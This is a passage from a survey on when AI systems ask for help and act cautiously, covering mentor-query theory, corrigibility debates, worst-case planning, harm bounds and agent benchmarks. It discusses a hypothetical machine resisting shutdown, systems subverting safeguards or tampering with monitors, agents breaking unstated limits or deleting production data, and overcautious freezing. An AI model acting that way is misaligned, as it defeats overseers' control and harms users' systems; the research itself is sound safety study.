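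Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Take any event *E*, such as a poisoning, and imagine a model that agrees with the true world until *E* happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. While *E* has not happened, no observation can count against this model, so it keeps a constant share *c* of the true model's probability. If β is close enough to 1, the agent includes the model in its worst case, and any plan that causes *E* looks worthless. It then chooses another plan or defers. If the true model has a prior probability of *w*, the chance that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

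(1 − β)/(*cw*).

If *w* is 1 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep this chance below 1 per cent. Nobody has to tell the agent what *E* is or that it is bad.

This protects only against new events. The theorem no longer excludes a harm once the mentor has caused it, and does not distinguish harmful new events from harmless ones. It also does not make the agent behave like the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and a half for tails. The agent comes to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The main obstacle is computation, since nobody can calculate the agent's beliefs except for very simple sets of models.

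| Model | What it assumes about the mentor | What connects a new situation to old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2019 | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | A finite list of hypotheses over finitely many states; no measure of similarity |
| Cohen and Hutter, 2020 | Follows some policy on the agent's list; safe only if people can trust it to be | Beliefs over a list of world-models that includes the true one; no measure of similarity |
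| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follows a fixed policy from a known class, possibly a poor one | Advice for one input is nearly as safe for inputs close to it |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | As in 2024 | Advice for one state also leads to nearly the same next states |

### Learning when to ask

In experiments, learning when to ask for help has proved hard. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 19 simulated environments, including grid mazes and video games. A novice that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones and can hand control to an expert it has never worked with, then take it back. Each step under the expert's control reduces the novice's reward, and at the highest penalty a novice that hands over every step receives about zero. Danesh and colleagues trained more than 2,600 policies with 23 methods. No method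 was consistently best, and the policies performed far worse than the best policy they could find by training directly on the test tasks with the expert present. They used that policy as their standard because people find it hard to judge exactly when an AI needs help.

The theory also assumes that the mentor behaves the same way throughout. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) tests ConformalDAgger, a method for learning from experts whose behaviour may change. It uses conformal prediction to track how well the learner predicts the expert, and asks for more help when the predictions start to fail. The expert intervened about 20 per cent of the time before the change and about 60 per cent by the fifth episode. At the change, the learner's predicted range missed the expert's action at most 40 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a baseline. The method had no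 advantage over the baselines when the expert stayed the same, or when the environment changed instead.

Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared methods that consult an expert controller during training. They varied how well the expert was tuned, biased its actions and added noise to its observations. No method did best in every setting. One did worse than learning without an expert when the expert was already close to the best performance that unaided learning could reach. Methods that rely on the expert's actions early in training collapsed when the expert was badly tuned. Their rule for choosing a method requires knowing the expert's quality beforehand.

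Most of these systems also try to ask less as they learn, which is risky if the hard cases come late. In a pilot experiment from *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner with a limited budget of questions used nearly all of it before its environment changed, and made only 1.0 to 1.6 calls for advice afterward. A version that discarded stored advice when it no longer seemed certain took 150 episodes to recover, while a version that stored no advice took 92. The pilot was too small to separate the possible causes, but a fixed budget offers little protection once a learner has used it up.

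In *EAPO* (2025), an expert answers the model's questions less often as training proceeds, with probability 1/*s* at step *s*. This teaches self-reliance, but the schedule does not depend on whether the model has become reliable on the cases it asks about. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), language models trained with a reward for well-chosen questions asked better ones and completed more tasks.

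### The person who answers

Plaut and colleagues measure the learner against its mentor, so their guarantee doesn't protect against the mentor's own mistakes. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe three times in ten, a learner with no regret may do so just as often. They suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no available mentor is almost always safe.

The cases that a person lacks the experience to judge may include those where a task AI would be most useful. A cook can say whether a burrito smells wrong, but has no experience with a filling that contains a new synthetic protein. The cook can still answer yes or no, just as the formal mentor always has an action to offer. The learner cannot tell a considered answer from a guess, and it stores either one and applies it to similar cases.

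Cohen and Hutter point out a further weakness in relying on mentors to step in. A person may be unable to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves, because it is too complicated to do by accident. This is a good reason to ask "What would you do here?" instead of "May I do this?" In all the mentor models above, the mentor chooses the action, so nobody has to judge a plan the learner invented. The drawback is that a person can only offer plans a person would think of, so a system meant to find a new cure would get little help this way with the step that makes the cure new.

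In the models, the mentor also sees the situation itself. A real system has to describe it, and the description can determine the answer. In Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility*, an ageing billionaire asks his valet for the family photograph albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look at everything, so the valet can change the will by choosing which photographs go on top. A fair valet would choose a representative selection, or ask which criteria matter to his employer. But it is no longer obvious which selection is fair if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also enjoys flattery and could easily coax him into admitting it. If the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, the valet also has to choose whether to go by who the man is now, who he was,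 or who he remembers being.

In another version, the billionaire wants to give to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good. Almost anything the valet teaches him will shape what he ends up valuing. Armstrong thinks a system could learn to avoid obvious abuses such as threats and lies. But if it could persuade anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, no list of forbidden techniques would be complete. Designers would have to compare where the person ended up with where they ought to have ended up, and that requires most of the knowledge of human values that asking the person was meant to replace. Armstrong still sees a use for weaker safeguards, such as training a system to give accurate and informative answers, while people work on the larger problem.

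Christiano replied that designers could instead look at what the system is trying to do. He would not want an AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. If he asked it what it was trying to achieve and it admitted this, he could tell it to stop. If it lied, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency, unless it was building an elaborate web of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead, as when a valet truthfully says he is helping his employer write the best will he can. Another commenter described an honest AI whose understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased and whose arguments happen to be very convincing. The user could ask many questions, receive honest answers and still adopt a mistaken value. Christiano agreed that such problems exist but considered them less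 urgent than preventing an AI from working against its user.

Christiano's test addresses systems that have an incentive to get a particular answer. The mentor-query algorithms have no such incentive, since they receive no reward for steering the mentor. Honest but biased advice is a danger in either case, and a system that asks many questions over a long period has many chances to change the person it is asking.

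### Fully updated deference

Designers might hope to give a system a reason to ask, and to accept correction, by making it uncertain about what people want. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley developed a model called the *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility function (a numerical measure of how good outcomes are for that person). The machine doesn't know the function and infers it from what the person does.

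A machine that is unsure what the user wants can expect a better result if it asks before acting. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the user wants it, −20 if not, and 0 if the machine drops it. If the probability that the user wants the plan is *p*, going ahead is worth 30*p* − 20 on average. If the machine asks first and the user answers correctly, it gets 10 when the plan is good and 0 otherwise, for an average of 10*p*. At *p* = 0.6, going ahead is worth −2 and asking is worth 6. Asking is better than going ahead at every *p* below 1, and equal at *p* = 1. The machine lets the user switch it off for the same reason, as an attempt to do so is evidence that the plan was bad.

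Now suppose that asking causes a delay, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1. Asking is then worth 10*p* − 1, and the machine goes ahead without asking once *p* is above 0.95. The machine values a question only for what it expects to learn from the answer. This is harmless if the machine is right about what the user wants, but *p* is its own estimate, which could be wrong.

MIRI calls the resulting problem *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that has three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its horrified programmer reaches for the off switch, and the machine learns that blue paperclips are wrong. It could let the programmer switch it off, on the reasoning that people left to themselves will pursue what they want.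 But by its own standards it does better to prevent the shutdown, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and fill the universe with whichever they prefer. The person matters to it only as a source of information, so once it has the information, its goal gives it no reason to defer.

Russell objected that the example assumes its conclusion. A machine becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gives zero probability to everything else people might want. A machine with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that differed from it by only 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He saw no problem with a machine resisting shutdown to continue observing if observing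 was guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, the machine would again have a reason to let people decide.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects further evidence to settle its remaining doubts, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects that any rule designers can now write for inferring values from behaviour would infer values far from the ones people hold, so a machine that maximised them would destroy nearly everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce a machine that people could trust to act on its own, but it still would not let them correct the rule.

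According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is over whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence can correct. In learning theory, this is the question of realizability. Kosoy assumes that the true world and advisor are among the hypotheses, Cohen and Hutter assume the same of their lists, and Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to the known class. Each theory counts it as a success when the learner no longer needs to ask. But if the right answer is missing from the list, a learner that asks less has only stopped finding out about its mistakes. The learner in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would at least have no reason to resist correction, because it imitates a mentor rather than trying to bring about a future it has inferred the mentor would like.

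Christiano's 2017 post *Corrigibility* proposes a different source of deference. A system that tries to infer someone's long-term values will become that person's adversary if its inference is even slightly off. Christiano would instead have the system act on the person's short-term preferences, which include the wish to be able to switch it off. The system then shuts down because the person wants it to, whatever it has learned about their other goals. This requires knowing much less about the person's values, because it is far easier to predict that people dislike being misled, or that they press the off button because they want the machine to stop, than to work out what they would want in the long run. Christiano expects such predictions to improve as systems become more capable. But the system also learns to make them from examples, and he concedes that deference learned this way does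 not protect against the learning failing in unfamiliar situations.

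## Acting cautiously without an answer

A system cannot always get an answer before it has to act, and a narrow goal gives it little guidance on how to act. A perfect concept of a burrito would include only real, safe burritos, but a system using it could still rob a shop for the beans or build a nanomachine to assemble the tortilla, since either method could produce such a burrito.

### Ordinary ways to make a burrito

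Conservative planning applies the same caution to the steps as to the goal. A conservative planner makes a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, because people usually make burritos that way. Yudkowsky does not intend this to severely limit the system. Suppose an AI watches people run around in a video game and then has to get a box to the far end of a room. If it can fly but plans to push the box along the ground, as the people would have, its plan is conservative.

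In one of two versions of the idea, the system looks for a plan with few or no unusual steps. In the other, it looks for the best plan and flags any unusual steps for a person to check. The two can lead to different plans when every ordinary plan has a serious drawback. If cooking would cause large side effects and a nanomachine would not, the first system may choose cooking, while the second can show the user the nanomachine step and explain its advantage. But the user has to judge the nanomachine, and if nobody is available to check the step, the system still has to hold back.

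Yudkowsky warns that if designers rely on conservatism to prevent disasters, it must have no loopholes, because a strong optimiser will search for whatever passes the test. He thinks the central idea might be simple enough to be safe, but even a fairly simple and narrow concept could include a few dangerous instances, and a powerful search might find them.

A test of whether a plan is familiar can easily have a loophole. Suppose each familiar step scores 1, each unfamiliar step scores 0, and a plan needs an average of at least 0.95 to pass. A four-step plan with one unfamiliar step scores 0.75 and fails. If the system adds 16 familiar but unnecessary steps, such as trips to the shop, the plan scores 19/20 and passes. Requiring every step to be familiar closes this loophole, but familiar steps can still add up to a dangerous plan, as they can for a quantilizer.

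### A veto for every part

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes applies a similar rule to the rewards that a system predicts. His post *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* starts from a theory of how the brain predicts rewards. Putting on a sock combines hand movements, foot movements and an idea of how socks stretch. The exact combination is new each time, so the brain cannot have stored a prediction of how rewarding it will be. Byrnes thinks it stores a prediction for each part and combines them. On this theory, people feel conflicted when a plan has both a very attractive part and a very unattractive one, as in the trolley problem, where the same action saves several lives and kills someone.

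Designers of a brain-like AI could choose how it combines the predictions. Byrnes describes a range of rules, from taking the minimum, through the mean, to the maximum. Suppose one plan gets the user a burrito (+10), saves an hour (+8) and takes the beans from a neighbour's kitchen without asking (−6). Another plan, buying the beans and cooking them, has parts worth +3, +2 and +1.

| Plan | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
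|---|---|---|---|
| Take the neighbour's beans | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| Buy beans and cook | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the minimum rule, one low-scoring part is enough to reject the whole plan, so the system buys the beans, whereas under the other two rules it takes the neighbour's.

A compromise between the minimum and the mean would also favour buying the beans here, provided that the minimum gets more than about 22 per cent of the weight. But if the first part were worth +100 instead of +10, the minimum would need more than 82 per cent. A large enough reward can outweigh an objection under any such compromise, but not under the pure minimum. This is Byrnes's reason for the veto. He is somewhat hopeful that designers could give a system an immediate negative reaction to the thought of deceiving its operator. He thinks letting that reaction veto the plan would be easier than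 ensuring that no other motive ever outweighs it.

He also suggests that the system could pause when it detects a conflict. Its operators would suppress one side of the conflict, see what the system then thinks, rewind, and do the same with the other side. They would then reinforce the result they preferred. This would require tools for reading the system's thoughts.

Byrnes lists several ways the proposal could fail. Designers have to set a threshold for the veto or the conflict detector, and a bad choice either stops the system from doing anything or lets important cases through. The mechanism may not match what people mean by conflict or caution. The system might also try to subvert the mechanism if it doesn't like having it. He calls the proposal vague and only one piece of a very incomplete story.

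A false alarm about any part can also block a good plan, so longer plans are more likely to be wrongly blocked. If each part has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly receiving a negative prediction, a harmless plan with 50 parts passes only about 36 per cent of the time. The veto also works only if some part of a bad plan looks bad to the system, so it won't keep a poison out of the burrito if the system has no objection to that poison. Byrnes assumes that the system starts with roughly the values and habits of a helpful person.

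### Planning for the worst reward

A system can also be cautious about what its designers left out by keeping several hypotheses about what they want and judging each plan by the hypothesis under which the plan does worst.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed an early version for robots. They treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. Let *w* be the true weights on features such as grass or dirt, and *w*′ the weights the designer writes down. The robot assumes that

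P(*w*′ | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ′),

where φ′ is the average feature count of the behaviour that *w*′ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at the task. Designers are therefore likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a probability for each possible *w*.

Suppose the designer, Alice, tests her robot on a map with only grass, dirt and a target, and the real world also contains lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot learns nothing about how bad lava is. It takes a sample of plausible weights and chooses the path ξ that maximises

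min<sub>*w*</sub> *w* · φ(ξ).

Some of the sampled weights make lava terrible, so the robot goes round it, although Alice never mentioned lava.

A stricter version takes the minimum separately at each step of the path. Suppose a path crosses a red cell and a blue cell. One hypothesis gives red −5 and blue +3, and the other gives red +3 and blue −5. The whole path scores −2 under both hypotheses, but the stepwise version scores it −10. In the tests, the stepwise version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot had only a sample of the possible weights, and the whole-path version needs a single set of weights in that sample to give every kind of terrain a low score.

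On maps where 5 per cent of the cells were lava, the method entered lava less often than a robot that took its reward literally. The method did worse when the robot first sorted its sensor readings into grass, dirt and target, because it then had to classify lava as one of the three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava. They expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to fixing this.

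### Bounding the chance of harm

The same approach can cover uncertainty about what an action will cause. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee whose members have different theories, all equally compatible with the data, and nobody knows which one is correct. The committee can avoid underestimating the true risk by using its members' highest estimate, whereas an average may give too little weight to the member who is right.

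A real system has many theories, some of them absurd, so it has to decide which to count. Bengio and colleagues rank them by their probability given the data. They keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. The system's bound is the highest estimate of harm among the theories they keep. Suppose four theories predict the following for one action.

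| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 30% |
| D | 5% | 90% |

The average estimate is 8.6 per cent. With α = 0.2, the system keeps only A and B, and the bound is 2 per cent. With α = 0.08, it also keeps C, and the bound is 30 per cent. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four, and the bound is 90 per cent.

The main theorem is that if the true theory had a prior probability of *p* and α is less than δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound, for any action at any time. The proof uses the fact that, in Bayesian learning, the posterior probability of the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ*p*. As long as it stays above that level, it is also above α, so the system keeps the true theory. The highest estimate among the theories it keeps is then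 at least as high as the true chance of harm.

This result does not require the data to come from one fixed source, so it covers a system whose own actions change what it sees. When the data do come from one fixed source, the system can follow a simpler rule and use the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which is D in the table. After enough data, this theory's estimate is never too low, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. Both results require the true theory to be on the list from the start.

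Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent had to learn which arms paid best, but the machine exploded if a single payout was too high. The agent started by giving all 1,024 possible settings of the machine equal probability, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates.

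Even a safeguard that knew the machine's true setting let the agent die often when it allowed a 10 per cent risk of death per action. An agent that took that risk on each of 25 turns would die about 93 per cent of the time. To keep the total risk over those turns at 1 per cent, the limit per action would have to be about 0.04 per cent.

The cautious rule can help when a system has two theories of harm that fit its data equally well. One theory defines harm as what actually happens to people, and the other defines it as what the monitoring equipment records. The two agree as long as the equipment works. With a small enough α, the system keeps both theories and avoids any action that either one predicts is harmful. If the first theory counts tampering with the equipment as harm, the system has a reason not to tamper.

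The more recent *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that a separate AI, which only makes predictions, should check another AI's actions. The checking AI would reject an action if the estimated chance of harm crossed a threshold, and would favour the safest option where a policy has several interpretations. *CIVeX* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to AI agents that use software tools. The system tests each action under several diagrams of cause and effect and carries it out only if it is confident, under every diagram, that the action will not make things worse. If the correct diagram is among them, the chance that the system takes a harmful action is at most the error rate allowed for a single diagram, however many there are, because a harmful action would also have to pass the test under the correct diagram.

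### When every action looks bad

Adding a hypothesis can only make worst-case planning stricter. Suppose each hypothesis has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly classing a harmless action as a disaster. The action is acceptable under all of 100 hypotheses about 37 per cent of the time, and under all of 1,000 about once in 23,000. Plausible hypotheses usually agree more than this, but for any given action, a long enough list will include a hypothesis under which it is a disaster. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

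*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one, if the danger depends on what a program does. A fixed blacklist fails too, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. The proof doesn't show how common errors are, so a checker might still do well on the programs people actually run. Blocking every program would catch every danger, so designers need to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety.

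One way to set the threshold is to use cases where the outcome is known. *CORA* (2026) describes a method for AI agents that operate phones. The system gives each proposed action a risk score and carries it out if the score is below a threshold. With *n* past actions to learn from, designers choose the highest threshold for which

(number of harmful actions that would have gone ahead + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ the permitted rate.

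A limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 examples, and with exactly 99 the threshold must block every harmful one. With 999 examples, it can let nine harmful ones through. The guarantee assumes that new actions are exchangeable with the old ones, and a system that invents new plans may break that assumption.

The limit also applies to harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the system blocks 98 of every 100 proposed actions and one of the two it carries out is harmful, it meets the 1 per cent limit, although half of what it does is harmful. The guarantee in CIVeX has the same weakness.

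### Choosing a default

Whatever the threshold, the system needs a default for when no action passes. The inverse reward design experiments show that a formula can include one without anyone noticing. Rewards have no natural zero, and a worst-case planner compares every option with whatever its designers set to zero. If one of two actions is worth zero under every hypothesis, the robot will choose the other only if it is worth more than zero under all of them. Setting the reward of the starting position to zero makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. The robot did best when its typical behaviour in training was set to zero, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the right choice would depend on the situation.

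*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that every situation includes a safe baseline action, and uses signals from an overseer to subtract a penalty from every other action's score. Suppose no harmful action can score more than 10 points above the baseline, and the overseer gives each harmful action a penalty of at least half a point. Multiplying the penalties by 20 then ensures that no harmful action beats the baseline. If the overseer can barely distinguish harmful actions from safe ones, the multiplier has to be much larger, which also lowers the score of any harmless action that the overseer penalises.

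The default can also be a person, as it is for Cohen and Hutter's agent when every plan looks worthless in the worst case. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that behaves similarly without a list of worst cases. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −*L*, a large loss, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a new plan and a great deal to lose. With *L* = 1,000, it would prefer a familiar reward of 0.8 to a new plan that would otherwise yield 1 but has more than a 0.02 per cent chance of leading permanently to −1,000. If the best plan it can find has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes the next step.

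Ebtekar and Cohen prove results like those for Cohen and Hutter's agent. Their agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and its own planning never triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. To learn from its mentors, the agent hands over control to them at random, less often as time passes. The decline is slow. Under the theorem's schedule, if each reward counts for 1 per cent less for every step of delay, mentors still act about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps.

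### Stopping halfway

Byrnes proposes that a system should do nothing if every option is unacceptable. One commenter suggested that the system might do better to keep its options open, gather information and talk to the people involved. Byrnes agreed that freezing forever is a bad strategy for people and would eventually be a bad one for AI, but he preferred freezing for systems that nobody trusts yet.

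Doing nothing is often safe before a job starts and dangerous in the middle of it. Suppose a system is frying burrito filling when the oil starts to smoke at a temperature its recipes don't mention. The system estimates the risk of a fire as follows.

| Option | Chance of fire |
|---|---|
| Stand still with the gas on | 20% |
| Carry the pan outside | 15% |
| Finish frying | 3% |
| Turn off the gas and cover the pan | 2% |

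If the system's limit is 1 per cent, it rejects the last three options and falls back on standing still, which is the most dangerous of the four. If it accepts anything safer than standing still, it may carry the pan outside. It does best by choosing the least risky of the four, but only if someone has included turning off the gas among its options.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set amount compared with giving no answer. A rise in the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent counts as 0.70, while a rise from 50 to 51 per cent counts as 0.04, although both add one case of harm in a hundred. The method assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Where it isn't, Bengio and his co-authors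 write that the threshold needs a separate analysis, and that a system that acts needs a cautious default action or policy.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) moves the check earlier. It defines a safe set of all states from which the system can still avoid a future failure. The safeguard tries to keep the system inside that set and steer it back to safety, instead of simply refusing to continue. A system using this rule would make sure it could turn off the gas before it lit the hob. The rule depends on how well the system represents its situation, since a system that does not represent the gas will count a burning hob as safe. The system can also use this check to decide when to ask a person for help, because a person has more time to answer while deciding what to cook than when the oil is already smoking.

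## What current AI agents do with unclear instructions

Most AI agents today are language models that work in a loop. The model proposes a command, a program called a harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops. Such an agent keeps no explicit list of candidate rules, and no theorem guarantees its behavior, but it can always ask its user a question. Since 2025, researchers have measured whether agents do so when instructions are unclear.

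### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 real software bug reports that human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from. GPT-4o shortened each report, mostly by cutting code and error messages. An agent then received the full report, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who knew the full report and answered only from it. When the prompt required the agent to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate on full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. For one model, asking questions raised the success rate on short reports by 74 per cent.

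Without that requirement, the agents almost never asked questions. In a second test, each agent received either a full or a short report, and the prompt encouraged questions to varying degrees.

| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked although the report was complete | Did not ask although the report was short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
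| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Strong | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% |

If one request in ten were incomplete, then out of 1,000 requests, Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement to ask would ask 82 useful questions and 27 needless ones. Llama would ask 94 useful questions and 837 needless ones, and its user would probably stop reading them. The test was also easy because the short reports looked very different from the full ones, whereas real users' vague reports tend to keep more technical detail.

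Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks in *LHAW*. They created 285 underspecified tasks by removing one or two pieces of information, such as which file to use, from tasks that agents could usually make progress on. A simulated user could supply the missing information through a special tool. The table covers the tool-use and programming tasks, where success means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

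| Model | Tool use: trials with a question | Tool use: success without and with the user | Programming: trials with a question | Programming: success without and with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

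GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking questions but also asked too many. Pu and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it flagged excessive questions in 38 per cent of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked any, compared with 8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked about code, and having a user to ask did not help it. It succeeded on 79 per cent of the underspecified programming tasks, compared with 96 per cent of the original ones. GPT-5.2 made up its loss by asking.

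How often a model asks also depends heavily on the set-up. On office tasks from the collection TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues found questions in 87 per cent of trials with GPT-5.2, 79 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 52, 23 and 0 per cent for the same models on underspecified tasks from the same collection, again with a tool for asking. The two models that asked did so, on average, only after 43 and 50 per cent of their actions, by which time an earlier action could already have done harm.

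A sentence in the prompt can also change how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that its user was sitting beside it, waiting for questions, and in another that the user was a busy executive. The model asked 266 questions across 300 trials in the first condition and 124 in the second, and the benefit it got from the user's answers fell by about a third. In the formal models, designers set a numerical threshold for caution, whereas here a remark about the user's schedule has a similar effect.

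Training can make agents better at deciding whether to ask for clarification. In one test, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of cases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of information help most with software tasks and uses the results to design the training.

### Missing goals and missing limits

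Agents notice some gaps in instructions much more readily than others. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote one complete version and six unclear versions of each of 48 computer tasks. They ran five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. An agent succeeded only if it finished the job and stayed within the task's limits, such as a rule against opening certain records.

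With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs. They succeeded in 12.5 per cent when the goal was missing and 33.7 per cent when the limits were ambiguous. When the limits were missing, no run succeeded. The agents still finished the job in 77.5 per cent of those runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, but they broke a limit in about 95 per cent.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the agent's average result on the complete version. Estimated success rose to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing. When limits were missing, it rose only to 3.2 per cent, which implies that the agents asked a question in roughly one in 25 of those runs.

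The score of zero is harsh, because a person could not obey an unmentioned rule either. But the low rate of questions matters for conservative concept learning, because an agent can finish a task without discovering that a limit was missing, whereas a missing goal stops the work and gives it a reason to ask. Agents asked questions in 26.6 per cent of unclear runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses.

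### Guessing at the target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied what happens when a wrong guess does damage. They gave agents 69 routine maintenance jobs on software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident or the known behaviour of a tool. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, varying how clearly it states the action, how precisely it names the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared production system. The agents ran without anyone approving their actions.

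Vague descriptions of the object caused the most harm. When the instruction identified the object exactly, 68 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and went no further than necessary. When it said something like "the old one" and several objects fitted, which is a small case of inductive ambiguity, the figure was 9 per cent. The agents still acted almost as often, in about 60 per cent of runs compared with 71 per cent. With the vaguest descriptions, they acted on something they should not have touched in about 45 per cent of all runs and did exactly the right thing in about 5 per cent.

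The potential damage hardly affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64 per cent when it would have spread. A cautious planner would treat these two cases very differently. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the object of an instruction is vague, the agent has a specific question to ask its user, whereas danger does not show the agent what information is missing.

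The models differed in how they held back. DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in 1.7 per cent of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 38 to 45 per cent, depending on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in its own company's harness and 10.5 per cent in another, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5 per cent of runs.

These were small or inexpensive models in simulated systems with confirmation switched off, so the rates don't predict how often accidents happen in practice. But such accidents do happen. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent, reportedly working on a test environment of the company PocketOS, deleted the company's production database and its backups.

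### What happens in use

In ordinary use, a person is often present to answer an agent's questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog summary by the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

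When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent of cases and to get approval before acting in 11 per cent. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or poorly timed, and that a planning feature in the product may encourage them. The percentages also depend on Claude's own sorting of the reasons into categories. The data can't show how often the agent should have asked but did not, which is the figure that matters most for safety.

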